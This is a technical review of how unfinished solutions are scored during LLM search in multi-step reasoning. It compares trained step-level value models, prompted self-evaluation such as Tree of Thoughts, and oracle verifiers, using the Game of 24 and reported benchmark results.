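# Step-level value models for multi-step reasoning, compared with LLM self-evaluation and oracle verifiers

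## The Game of 24 and three ways to score an unfinished solution

A step-level value model is trained to estimate how likely an unfinished solution is to end in a correct answer. Language models solve long problems one step at a time, and they often make an early mistake that later steps build on. A search program can avoid some of these errors by sampling several possible next steps and continuing only from the most promising, but it needs a way to score them.

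Three ways to score an unfinished solution recur in the literature. The first is a trained value model, such as the outcome-supervised model that Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) built from examples of finished solutions in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*. The second is a language model prompted to judge partial work without being trained to do so, an approach that *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) made well known. The third is an oracle verifier, an evaluator with access to the truth. Much of the work that compares them uses the Game of 24, a small arithmetic puzzle.

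### The puzzle and its tree

In the Game of 24, the player gets four whole numbers between 1 and 13 and has to make 24 from them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once. It became a common test for language models after Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on it. They took 1,362 puzzles from 4nums.com, which ranks them by how long people need to solve them, and used those ranked 901 to 1,000, which are fairly hard.

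A player given the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 might begin with 13 − 9 = 4. The new 4 replaces the 13 and the 9, leaving 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24, so the full solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Other first steps also work. For example, 13 − 10 = 3 leaves 3, 4 and 9, and (9 − 3) × 4 = 24.

Now suppose the player begins with 4 + 9 = 13. The sum is correct, so a teacher checking each line for errors would pass it, but the player can no longer reach 24. The remaining numbers are 10, 13 and 13. Combining the two 13s gives 26, 0, 1 or 169, and no operation with 10 turns any of these into 24. Combining the 10 with one of the 13s gives 23, 3, −3, 130, 10/13 or 13/10, and the other 13 cannot turn any of those into 24 either. Yao and colleagues reported in May 2023 that when GPT-4 wrote its steps straight through without search, around 60% of its attempts could no longer succeed after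 the first step. They give "4 + 9" as an example of such an opening.

The *state* is the set of numbers still left to combine. Hamm and Ajanovic (2026) use these states to define the game formally in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*. An action applies an operation to two of the remaining numbers and replaces them with the result, and the goal is the state that contains only 24. The results a player can still reach from 4, 4, 10 don't depend on how the player got there.

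The tree of possible states is small enough to count by hand. Four numbers contain six pairs, and each pair yields at most six results: a + b, a − b, b − a, a × b, a ÷ b and b ÷ a. The first step therefore has at most 36 choices. The second step has three numbers, which form three pairs and give at most 18 choices, and the last step has one pair and at most 6 choices. This allows at most 3,888 complete sequences of steps, or 4,573 states once the starting position and intermediate states are included. Hamm and Ajanovic measured an average of 3,698 states per puzzle. Repeated numbers and divisions by zero presumably account for most of the gap.

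Published figures for the size of the game vary a good deal because authors count differently. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats a + b and b + a as separate choices when calculating the tree's branching. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) gives 1,152 paths, which matches counting one result per operation for each pair of numbers.

| Convention | Choices at each step | Complete lines |
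|---|---|---|
| Six results for each pair | 36, 18, 6 | 3,888 |
| Four operations for each ordered pair (Chen, Wang and colleagues) | 48, 24, 8 | 9,216 |
| Four operations for each unordered pair (matches *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*) | 24, 12, 4 | 1,152 |

By any of these counts, the tree is small enough for a computer to search completely almost at once. Chen, Wang and colleagues give a 35-line recursive solver. If only one number remains, the program compares it with 24. Otherwise it takes each pair in turn, computes the possible results, replaces the pair with each result and runs itself on the shorter list. A state is solvable if at least one branch ends at 24. The comparison allows a tiny rounding error because some solutions involve fractions. For example, the only solution for 3, 3, 8, 8 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3).

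This short program is the main reason the puzzle suits the study of evaluators. It can label every state in every puzzle exactly, with very little compute, so a researcher can check each judgement an evaluator makes as well as the final result. When a search fails, the labels also show whether the evaluator was responsible. It was if the search dropped a solvable candidate, but no evaluator could have helped if none of the candidates was solvable. The puzzle also requires an evaluator to look ahead, because a harmless-looking step like 4 + 9 can make it unsolvable. Most reasoning tasks have no such program; for example, no short program can tell whether a half-finished proof can be completed.

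Countdown is a closely related game in which the target changes from puzzle to puzzle instead of always being 24. It comes from the numbers round of a television show, which draws six numbers from a pool containing 1 to 10 twice each and 25, 50, 75 and 100 once each (Alliot, 2015, *(The Final) Countdown*). Researchers have changed the rules in different ways, so results on "Countdown" are not always for the same game. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason through Learning and Forgetting* (Ni, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses four numbers from 1 to 99 and a target between 10 and 100. *LLM-First Search* (2025) uses three, five or seven numbers and lets the player leave some of them out.

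Exact labels take little compute in the Game of 24 because there are few combinations to check. *ChainSearch* (2026) counts 30,965,760 ways to order, bracket and combine one set of six numbers, before removing duplicates and invalid calculations; the same formula gives 7,680 for four. It also notes that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the list of numbers grows.

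### Generators, evaluators and search

The *generator*, which some papers call the policy, is the language model that proposes next steps. In the Game of 24, it receives a prompt containing the remaining numbers and lists some of the possible operations, usually with the numbers each would leave. The list need not be complete. The worked example in the prompt of Chen, Wang and colleagues lists eight next steps for a four-number state.

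The *evaluator* is whatever scores the results. Different papers call it a discriminator, critic, verifier or value function. It may be a separate network, the generator under a different prompt, or ordinary code. A search method then uses the scores, and most of the experiments use one of three such methods.

*Re-ranking*, or best-of-N, is the simplest way to use an evaluator. The generator writes N complete solutions, the evaluator scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. The evaluator doesn't affect how the solutions are generated, so if all N start with the dead end 4 + 9, it has no correct solution to choose.

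*Beam search* uses the evaluator at every step. It keeps the b best-scored states, generates continuations of each, scores the new states and again keeps only the best b. In the version of Yu and colleagues, a budget of K candidates per step gives each surviving path K/b continuations, so K = 20 and b = 5 gives each path four. Beam search never returns to a discarded state. With b = 1, the search fails if the evaluator even once scores 10, 13, 13 above 4, 4, 10, whereas a wider beam might have kept both states.

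*Monte Carlo tree search* can return to states that it earlier left alone. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, describe their version as five phases in a loop:

1. Selection takes the highest-scoring partial solution found so far.
2. Expansion asks the generator for possible next steps from it.
3. Simulation lets the generator continue from each new step to the end. Such a continuation is a *rollout*.
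4. Evaluation scores the finished rollouts, and each new step inherits the score of its best one.
5. Backpropagation records the new scores, which may change what the program selects next time round.

Other versions add a bonus for rarely visited states during selection, so that the search does not keep following one state because of a lucky early score. The extra flexibility requires a lot of computation. In Ni and colleagues' implementation, beam search needs 8 rounds of calls to the language model for a batch of puzzles, while 100 iterations of Monte Carlo tree search need up to 800 rounds.

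### Solvable, and likely to succeed

The question of whether 4, 4, 10 is a good state has two sensible interpretations, and papers on evaluators do not always make clear which one they use.

One way to score an unfinished solution is by whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. The answer is yes or no, and it depends only on arithmetic, not on who is playing. Chen, Wang and colleagues call a legal step *viable* if it can still lead to a solution and *inviable* if it is unpromising.

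A partial solution can also be scored by how likely a particular generator is to finish it correctly. Yu and colleagues define its value this way, as the probability that the final answer is correct given the question and the steps so far. This value is a prediction about the final answer, not a judgement of whether the existing steps are free of errors. It depends on the generator as well as the partial solution, since a different generator would continue differently.

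The difference shows up clearly as a pair of formulas. Write s for a state, a for a legal step and s·a for the state that the step leads to. Let solvable(s) be 1 or 0, and let V(s) be the probability that generator g succeeds from s. Then

solvable(s) = max over a of solvable(s·a)

V(s) = sum over a of g(a | s) × V(s·a)

where g(a | s) is the probability that the generator takes step a. Both start from the same end points, 1 for a finished line that makes 24 and 0 for any other. But solvability takes the best branch, and value takes the average over the branches weighted by the generator's habits.

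The state 4, 4, 10 is solvable regardless of the generator, but the chance of solving it depends on the generator. Of the 18 possible next steps, only two leave the puzzle solvable, and these subtract one or the other 4 from the 10. Each leaves 4 and 6, which can be combined in six ways, one of which gives 24. A generator that picked its steps at random would therefore succeed with probability 2/18 × 1/6 = 1/54, a little under 2%, while one that reliably finds 4 × 6 would succeed nearly every time.

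The two quantities agree on unsolvable states, which have value zero for every generator. They differ among solvable states, sometimes for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Chen, Wang and colleagues had their generators merge the three steps into a single expression at the end. The smaller models frequently copied an expression from the examples in the prompt instead, so they gave a wrong answer even though they had already solved the puzzle.

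One can compute solvability, but usually has to estimate value by sampling rollouts from the state and counting how many succeed. Estimates from small samples are unreliable. If a generator succeeds from some state one time in twenty, there is about a 36% chance that twenty rollouts will all fail, which makes the state look like a dead end.

There is a further wrinkle, which is that a state's worth also depends on what the search can do. Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026), in *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, treat the generator as a fixed set of probabilities for moving from one state to another, and allow the search to go back to any state it has already seen. They measure a state by the expected number of generated steps that the best possible search needs to reach the target. Call this O(x). For a state x, let L be the set of states with a lower cost than x, and P(x, y) the probability that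 the generator moves from x to y. Then

O(x) = (1 + sum over y in L of P(x, y) × O(y)) / P(x, L)

In words, the search keeps drawing next steps from x until it gets one that is better than x, and then moves there.

Applied to the random generator at 4, 4, 10, this takes 15 steps on average, nine to find one of the two good steps and six more to hit 4 × 6. Without going back, the generator would need an average of 54 complete two-step attempts, or 108 steps. The difference comes entirely from the evaluator recognising a bad intermediate state before the line is finished. In an example that Azarmehr and colleagues construct, each of n steps has an even chance of hitting a dead end. The optimal search needs 2n generated steps on average, while independent attempts need a number that grows like 2 to the power n. Their optimal search assumes exact knowledge of O(x), which no real evaluator has.

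### Three things called an oracle

The word "oracle" causes similar trouble, because papers use it for at least three different things.

Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, use an *exact solver* as an evaluator in the Game of 24. The solver is a simple recursive program that labels each state by checking whether its numbers can reach 24. They keep the generator fixed, so the success rate shows how much a search could gain from a better evaluator alone. It need not reach 100%, because the generator may never propose a solvable state. This success rate is a ceiling only for evaluators that judge solvability. The solver rates all solvable states equally, so an evaluator that ranked them by how well this generator handles them could in principle do better when the beam has room for only a few.

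A *final-answer checker* labels only finished solutions. For the Game of 24, it is even simpler than the solver. The checker in *interwhen* (2026), a system that verifies a model's reasoning as the model produces it, tests whether an expression uses all four numbers exactly once and equals 24. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) defines the general form as a function O(Q, C) that returns 1 if candidate C is a fully correct solution to question Q and 0 otherwise, and notes that it is typically unavailable for research mathematics. Yao and colleagues were referring to such a checker when they described an "oracle setup", in which they drew up to 100 samples for a puzzle and gave credit for the best one.

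Such a checker cannot score 10, 13, 13. It can reject the lines that follow from that state only once they are complete, one at a time. Running it on every possible ending gives an exact solver in a small tree, but this is impractical in a large one, where the search has no guidance until it happens to reach a correct solution. Chen, White and colleagues saw this in experiments on turning questions into database queries. Early in a tree search, before the search had found a correct program, every step could receive a score of 0, leaving no basis for choosing among them.

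A *simulated evaluator* adds deliberate errors to correct judgments, so that the experimenter can set its accuracy and observe the effect on the search. Chen, White and colleagues compute a true score s between 0 and 1 and draw a random number. If the number falls below a threshold τ, the evaluator returns s; otherwise it returns 1 − s. Chen, Wang and colleagues instead set the probability that the evaluator selects a viable step from the candidates, at levels from 20% to 100%. An "80% oracle" therefore means different things in the two papers. Both papers add errors at random, while a real evaluator may make the same mistake on every state of the same kind.

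### How to measure an evaluator

An evaluator that calls all 18 possible steps from 4, 4, 10 hopeless would be right about 16 of them, an accuracy of 89%. It would still be useless, because it would miss the two steps that can lead to 24. Solvable states are often rare among the candidates, so plain accuracy is not very informative, and researchers mostly report other measures.

*Pairwise accuracy* is how often a correct candidate gets a higher score than a wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. The metric measures only ranking, so scores that are too high or too low overall do not affect it. Chen, White and colleagues use it as their main measure of discrimination. Pairwise accuracy can be lower than accuracy on individual candidates. If a simulated evaluator scores each candidate 0 or 1 and is right with probability 0.8, it places the correct candidate strictly above the wrong one in only 64% of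 pairs (0.8 × 0.8). Another 32% are ties, and the remaining 4% are reversed.

*F1* applies to yes-or-no verdicts. For the class "solvable", precision is the share of states judged solvable that actually are, and recall is the share of solvable states that are judged solvable. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of both classes, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. The evaluator that rejected everything has an F1 of 0.94 for "unsolvable" and 0 for "solvable", so its macro F1 is 0.47.

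Macro F1 and pairwise accuracy can disagree. Chen, White and colleagues tested CodeLlama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters as evaluators on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. Both had a macro F1 of 38.7%, as expected if they gave nearly every program the same verdict. But the smaller model's pairwise accuracy was 48.6%, no better than guessing, while the larger model's was 62.2%. The larger model's scores therefore contained some information about which program was better, even though its verdicts did not show it. A method that only compares candidates relies on that information, not on the verdicts.

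Chen, White and colleagues also report two measures for whole batches of candidates. *Hit@1* is the share of batches in which the top-scored candidate is correct, which is close to what matters for re-ranking. *Mean reciprocal rank* also gives partial credit when the highest-ranked correct candidate isn't first. A batch scores 1 if that candidate is first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, and the measure is the average over batches.

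Users ultimately care about the *success rate of the whole search*, the share of puzzles that the complete system solves. A beam of five can return five answers, so this rate depends heavily on whether a puzzle counts as solved when any one of them is right. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore report an average success rate, in which a puzzle with one correct answer out of five contributes 0.2 instead of 1. The success rate also depends on the generator, the width of the beam and the number of samples, as well as on the evaluator. Using it to assess the evaluator requires holding the other factors fixed, as Mendes and Ritter do when they run the same generator with different evaluators.

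## The case for training a value model

The unfinished solution most worth continuing is the one most likely to end in a correct answer, so advocates of trained value models argue that an evaluator should predict that likelihood directly. They add that it can learn this from final answers alone, so nobody has to grade individual steps.

Yu and colleagues made this argument in 2023, pointing out that grading steps for correctness ignores where they lead, so an opening like 4 + 9 passes. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) adds a reason specific to beam search, which has to compare both continuations of the same partial solution and partial solutions that have nothing in common. A probability of success means the same thing in both comparisons. The paper's evaluator, which estimates that probability, gave the best accuracy in beam search with two Qwen2.5-Math generators, both on competition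 problems and on Chinese university entrance questions from outside its training data.

Exact training targets for a value model are hard to compute. The value of a state is an average over all the ways the generator might continue, and the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the length of the solution. Yu and colleagues' outcome-supervised value model (OVM) avoids this calculation.

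### Training on final answers

For the Game of 24, Yu and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on puzzles 1 to 900 and their solutions, which a program had enumerated. This became the generator.
2. They sampled 100 solutions to each of the 900 puzzles from it, 90,000 in all.
3. A final-answer checker gave each solution a label, 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise.
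4. They copied that label to every token of the solution, so each prefix of a successful solution also had the label 1, and each prefix of a failed one had 0.
5. They made the evaluator from a copy of the generator with an extra linear layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to minimise the squared difference between that number and the label.

The fourth step can label a good move as a failure. Suppose the generator opens well with 13 − 9, leaving 4, 4 and 10, but then makes a mistake. The opening gets the copied failure label. Other samples that start with 13 − 9 reach 24, so the same opening is also labelled a success. Minimising squared error then pulls its score towards the average of these labels.

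To see this, take a prefix that occurs in n sampled solutions, of which c end correctly. Let y₁ to yₙ be their labels and v the score that the evaluator gives the prefix. The part of the training loss that depends on v is

L(v) = (v − y₁)² + … + (v − yₙ)²

The derivative of the loss is 2(nv − c), since the labels add up to c. It is zero at v = c/n, which is the minimum because the loss curves upwards. The best-fitting score is therefore the share of sampled continuations that end correctly.

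If 10 samples pass through the state 4, 4, 10 and three of them reach 24, the squared-error loss for a score v is 3(1 − v)² + 7v². The loss is 3 for a score of 0, 7 for a score of 1, and 2.5 for a score of 0.5. It is lowest, at 2.1, when the score is 0.3, the share of samples that reached 24. With more samples, this share approaches the probability that this generator succeeds from this state, which is the state's value by definition.

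The derivation assumes that the evaluator can assign a separate score to every prefix. A real network can't, and in longer problems separate scores would be useless anyway, because two written solutions to a word problem rarely share their exact wording for long. Most prefixes therefore occur only once, and their share of successes is either 0 or 1. The network has to average over similar prefixes instead, and nothing in the derivation guarantees that it will average over the right ones. This is less of a problem in the Game of 24, where steps are short and the generator often produces the same ones again. Even there, an estimate of 0.3 from 10 samples has a standard error of about 0.14.

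*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) objects that label copying gives every prefix of a solution the same outcome label, regardless of how much each contributed. This is true of any single solution, but the errors are noise that averages out over many. The paper proposes requiring only that the predicted values along a solution match its outcome in aggregate. This lets values differ between prefixes, but many sets of values have the same aggregate, so the squared-error argument no longer determines each one. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applied label copying to 2.5 million reasoning traces, on the grounds that the rest of any sampled solution is itself a rollout from the prefix before it.

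### Results on the Game of 24

The fine-tuned generator solved 11% of the test puzzles when it always took the most likely next token. Majority voting over 100 samples raised this to only 11.7%. Beam search with the value model solved 78.7% using 20 sampled paths and 98.3% using 100.

The comparison with re-ranking is more informative because Yu and colleagues used the same trained network for both methods. The network serves as an outcome reward model (ORM) on finished solutions and as a value model on unfinished ones. Any difference in results therefore comes from using the scores during the search instead of only at the end.

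| Sampled paths | Re-ranking by the ORM | Beam search with the value model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65.3% | 78.7% | 13.4 |
| 50 | 86.3% | 92.7% | 6.4 |
| 80 | 95.7% | 97.3% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 95.3% | 98.3% | 3.0 |

The advantage shrinks as the number of samples grows, because a large set usually contains a correct solution even without guidance. About 8.8% of the generator's unguided samples were correct. If every sample on every puzzle had that chance, 20 samples would include at least one correct solution 84% of the time, and 100 samples almost always would. These figures are rough because puzzles differ in difficulty. With 100 samples, the evaluator mostly has to recognise a correct solution that is already there, while with 20 it can add more by steering the generator away from dead ends.

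The beam search results are also slightly inflated, because Yu and colleagues report the best beam size for each number of samples. This hardly matters with 20 samples, where even the worst beam size beat re-ranking, solving 72.3% of problems. With 100 samples, only three of the eight beam sizes beat re-ranking, and a beam size of one solved 84.3%. The 13-point advantage with 20 samples is therefore much better evidence for step-level values than the 3-point advantage with 100.

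Yu and colleagues also list the 74% that Yao and colleagues reported for GPT-4 with Tree of Thoughts, and estimate from a graph in the earlier paper that the search used about 60 samples. The two systems differ in generator, evaluator and budget, so the results aren't directly comparable. More importantly, the Llama generator had trained on 900 solved puzzles of the same game and its evaluator on 90,000 attempts at them, while GPT-4 was only prompted. The result shows that a small specialised system can beat a large general one on the task it was trained for, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of a trained evaluator.

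### The same generator with different evaluators

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) ran a fairer test in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*. Their system, TS-LLM, also pairs a fine-tuned Llama2-7B generator with a trained Llama2-7B value model. They kept the generator and a breadth-first search fixed and changed only the evaluator. On the Game of 24, the search solved 9.2% of puzzles with a prompted Llama2-7B as the evaluator, 21.0% with a prompted GPT-3.5, and 64.8% with the trained value model. The generator alone solved 12.7%, so searching with the prompted Llama2-7B was worse than not searching.

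This is strong evidence that training helps, though the prompted models had not been trained on the puzzle and GPT-3.5 is a weak judge by current standards. With GPT-3.5 as the generator, the trained value model raised accuracy much less, from 15.5% to 19.1%. This may be because GPT-3.5 proposed too few good steps for any evaluator to choose from, or because the value model transferred poorly to text from a different generator, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

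With the trained evaluator and the fine-tuned generator, raising the maximum number of candidates per state from 6 to 20 and then to 50 increased accuracy from 43.2% to 64.8% and then to 74.6%.

Comparing methods by the number of finished answers ignores the text that a tree search generates and discards, so Feng and colleagues also compared them at similar numbers of generated tokens. On the Game of 24, a vote weighted by a trained ORM reached 50.6% with 684 tokens per puzzle. Breadth-first search with the value model reached 64.8% with 369 tokens, and a form of Monte Carlo tree search reached 71.3% with 670.

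The advantage disappeared on GSM8K's word problems, where the weighted vote scored 52.3% with 500 tokens and the value-guided search scored 52.5% with 485. Token counts also exclude some of the search's computation, because it runs the value model at every intermediate step. Most of the tree searches took two to three times as long as writing a single answer, and Feng and colleagues found them less efficient in practice than sampling ten answers and voting.

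Yu and colleagues found similarly modest gains on GSM8K. With Llama2-7B as the generator, beam search scored 69.0% against 65.5% for re-ranking with 20 samples, and 73.8% against 71.9% with 100. With the stronger Mistral-7B, it scored 82.6% against 81.8% with 20 samples, and both methods reached 84.7% with 100. Correct steps in these word problems seldom lead to a dead end, so a look-ahead score helps less.

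### Other ways to obtain value targets

Label copying takes little computation, but each solution gives each prefix only one noisy label. Other methods use more computation to get a better target.

The most direct way to get training labels for a value model is to estimate the value of each prefix from several rollouts. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) used such rollouts to label steps without human annotators. Reinforcement learning and re-ranking with the resulting evaluator raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 89.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 43.5% on MATH, a collection of competition problems.

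Each additional rollout improves the estimate but takes more compute. The 90,000 Game of 24 solutions in the OVM training set contain 360,914 steps, so eight rollouts from each step would require up to 2.9 million extra continuations. The GSM8K set has about 3.4 million steps and would require nearly 27 million.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this computation by using binary search to find the fatal error in a failed solution. If two of three rollouts from the middle of the solution succeed, the midpoint gets an estimate of 0.67 and the error must come later. If none succeeds, the error probably came earlier. A 16-step solution needs about four checks instead of 16. The method also stores its rollouts in a tree and starts later searches from them.

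*Temporal-difference learning* uses the value model's own predictions as part of the target. Feng and colleagues construct their targets either from the final outcome alone or with a method called TD-λ. When the only reward comes at the end, the TD-λ target for step t is

z(t) = (1 − λ) × V(t + 1) + λ × z(t + 1)

where V is the model's current prediction, λ is a number between 0 and 1, and the last target is the actual outcome. With λ = 1, this is the copied label. With λ = 0.5, a state whose next state has a predicted value of 0.6, but whose solution then fails at once, gets a target of 0.3 instead of 0. The method needs no extra samples and makes the targets less noisy, but any errors in the model's predictions leak into its training.

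Tree search combines both ideas. *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) starts with about 15,000 questions and their final answers, but no worked solutions, and runs a Monte Carlo tree search on each question. A finished solution scores 1 if its answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. An unfinished one gets the value model's prediction in place of a rollout. Each state's training target is the average of the scores backed up to it during the search. At first the value model predicts roughly zero everywhere, so all the information comes from finished solutions. Its predictions improve over three rounds of search and training.

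The search reuses each continuation for every state along its path, but it still takes a lot of computation. Each round can run up to 6 million simulations, with ten trees per question and up to 40 simulations per tree.

Search also changes the training target slightly. Suppose a state has two possible next steps, which the generator takes equally often, and one always succeeds while the other always fails. Plain rollouts would estimate a 50% chance of success, but a search that learns to visit the good branch nine times out of ten would estimate 90%. The resulting value depends on both the generator and the search, and falls between the generator's own chance of success and solvability.

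Before training, the 7-billion-parameter generator scored 33.2% on MATH with two worked examples in its prompt. After training, it scored 53.6% without search, 61.8% with a majority vote over five answers, and 66.3% with a value-guided beam search of width three. Full tree search scored 64.0% and took about 10 seconds per problem, compared with 2.3 seconds for the beam search. Full tree search was therefore most useful for making training data.

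Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, whose method is called ReST-MCTS\*, also take their targets from a search tree, but they add a measure of progress. The target for a partial solution after k steps is

v(k) = max(v(k − 1) ± (1 − v(k − 1)) / (m + 1), 0)

starting from v(0) = 0. The sign is plus if the tree contains a correct answer that follows from the latest step, and minus otherwise. The number m is the fewest further steps needed to reach a correct answer; after a bad step, it keeps its previous value.

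In the Game of 24, a good opening such as 13 − 9 has two steps to go, so it scores 1/3. The next good step brings the score to 2/3 and the last to 1. The opening 4 + 9 scores 0. A second step that makes 24 unreachable after a good opening still scores 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9, so these targets are not probabilities of success. They also give the same score to any two solvable openings, even if the generator is much more likely to finish one than the other.

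The method needs correct final answers, a full search for each question and a value model to guide the first searches. Zhang and colleagues trained that first model on 473,400 samples, built from 11,554 science questions with worked solutions. They added steps from a weak language model and assumed these were wrong. The first round of self-training did not clearly beat majority voting, but after further rounds the value model helped reach 48.5% on MATH, compared with 42.5% for voting with a similar number of tokens.

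All of these methods need to know the final answers to the training questions. Mendes and Ritter's self-taught lookahead tries to do without them.

### Data, memory and unfamiliar problems

Yu and colleagues concede that their approach may need a lot of data and adds a second model, and that they did not test whether the evaluator generalises.

Feng and colleagues' GSM8K training set has 747,300 sampled solutions, but labelling them took only the 7,473 reference answers that came with the questions. The compute goes into generating the solutions and training on them. They found that step-level values need more sampled solutions than final-answer scores do. When they cut the GSM8K training data to a third, accuracy with value-guided search fell from 52.7% to 50.0%, while accuracy with the ORM-weighted vote did not fall.

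A hundred samples per question may be more than necessary. *LiteSearch* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used copied labels with only eight samples per question, or about 60,000 in total for GSM8K. Search with the resulting value model raised the accuracy of the Mixtral-8×7B generator from 60.7% to 82.3%, using about 550 generated tokens per problem. A value-weighted vote over 20 solutions reached 84.3% but used nearly five times as many tokens.

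The value model was least reliable on early steps, which are furthest from the outcome that supplies the label. In one example, it identified the correct solution once it was complete, but had scored the first two steps below the opening of a wrong solution. This is a problem for beam search because it discards most of its options early. Wang and colleagues partly corrected the early scores by blending them with the value of the generator's single most likely solution.

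Noisy labels are still a problem in recent work. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) compared a value model given only the current state with one also given 32 other attempts and their outcomes. The second learned faster and reached a lower training loss than both the first and a model given the true answer.

The memory objection is easier to answer. Two 7-billion-parameter models take about 28 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter, twice as much as the generator alone. Chen, Liao and colleagues avoid nearly all the extra memory by adding a single layer to the generator, so that the same network proposes steps and scores them. Feng and colleagues used separate models in their main experiments, but expected that sharing one network would also remove most of the extra computation, since the evaluator could reuse the generator's computation on the same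 text.

Generalisation is the most serious of the three, because a value model learns from a particular generator's attempts at particular problems. The later evidence is mixed but mostly encouraging. AlphaMath's training questions came from GSM8K and MATH, but its value-guided beam search also raised accuracy from 40.5% to 51.4% on Chinese entrance examination problems and from 26.1% to 33.1% on university science problems. However, the value model made confident mistakes on new questions, scoring many wrong solutions in the test set close to 1. The training set had no such cluster of wrong solutions.

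*ReST-RL* (2025) tested broader transfer, using a value model trained only on programming problems to guide Qwen3-8B in math and science. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 82.8% on MATH, but only from 23.4% to 23.8% on the harder Omni-MATH and from 44.9% to 46.0% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

Changing the generator can disrupt a value model as much as changing the subject. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) studied value models that guide reinforcement learning, where the generator keeps changing. A conventional value model, which outputs a number directly, became less reliable as the generator moved away from its starting point, while one that generates its assessment as text stayed more reliable. Retraining the value model can also help. When Feng and colleagues updated both the generator and the value model after a round of search on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 51.9% to 56.5%.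 Updating only the generator raised it to 54.1%, so keeping the old value model gives up part of the gain.

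## The case for letting the language model judge its own steps

Training a value model takes thousands of sampled solutions, and the model can become less reliable when the subject or the generator changes. Advocates of self-evaluation think a capable language model makes most of this work unnecessary, because a model that can reason in words towards a solution can also reason in words about whether a partial solution is likely to lead to a correct answer. Self-evaluation needs a prompt but no labels, and the same prompt produces a better evaluator whenever a better model comes out.

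Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed using a language model's deliberate reasoning to evaluate the states in a search. They compared this with the evaluation function that people programmed for the chess computer Deep Blue and the one that the Go program AlphaGo learned. They argued that a language model's reasoning is more flexible than programmed rules and needs less data than a learned function, and that its judgements need only be approximately right to help a search. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, describes the idea in terms of classical search, where a *heuristic* estimates how far a state is from the goal. The language model supplies the heuristic, and an ordinary program keeps track of the tree and decides which state to expand next.

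### Tree of Thoughts

For the Game of 24, Tree of Thoughts combines two prompts to GPT-4 with a beam search, which Yao and colleagues call breadth-first search.

Yao and colleagues use a *proposal prompt* with one worked example to have GPT-4 list possible next steps. They ask for the whole list in one reply to avoid duplicates. Sharon warns that such lists tend to concentrate on a few high-probability ideas and are often less varied than independent samples.

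The *value prompt* gives GPT-4 one state to label "sure", "likely" or "impossible" according to whether the numbers can reach 24. GPT-4 does a quick lookahead by trying a few combinations, and labels 5, 5 and 14 "sure" because they add up to 24. It also considers the size of the numbers, and labels 1, 2 and 3 "impossible" because they are too small. It labels a state "likely" when neither test settles the question.

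This prompt works much better for some states than others. With 4, 4 and 10, a few tries may well find (10 − 4) × 4. The dead end 10, 13, 13 is harder to reject because the numbers look about the right size: their sum is 36, and 13 + 13 − 10 is 16. Only a complete check shows that nothing works, so a sensible judge with a few tries would probably give the wrong answer, "likely".

GPT-4 judges each state three times, and the program turns the labels into a number. Yao and colleagues describe this conversion only as heuristic, but the choice of weights matters. If the program adds up the three judgements, with "sure" worth 20 points, "likely" 1 and "impossible" almost nothing, a state with one "sure" and two "likely" labels scores 22, while a state with three "likely" labels scores 3. One successful lookahead, which earns a "sure", therefore outweighs any combination of "likely" and "impossible"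 labels. If GPT-4 finds the solution from 4, 4, 10 in 40% of its attempts, three attempts will find it at least once 78% of the time. But a single mistaken "sure" also ranks a dead end above any solvable state whose solution GPT-4 missed in all three attempts.

The full search runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposes next steps from the four starting numbers.
2. It judges each resulting state three times.
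3. The program keeps the five states with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. GPT-4 proposes and judges again from each of the five, for the second step and then the third, after which one number remains.

This takes up to 11 proposal prompts per puzzle (1 + 5 + 5) and three judgements for every candidate on every list, so most calls are for evaluation.

### Results, cost and the source of the errors

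Yao and colleagues tested the search on 100 fairly hard puzzles in May 2023. For comparison, they had GPT-4 answer directly or write out its steps first (*chain of thought*).

| Method with GPT-4 | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Most common answer among 100 chains of thought | 9.0% |
| Direct answer, then up to 10 revisions | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
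| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one state | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five states | 74% |

The comparison favours the revision and best-of-100 methods because they use knowledge of which answers are correct. The search that kept five states still beat them all. It scored 74% on 100 puzzles, with a standard error of about 4 points, and a later rerun scored 69%.

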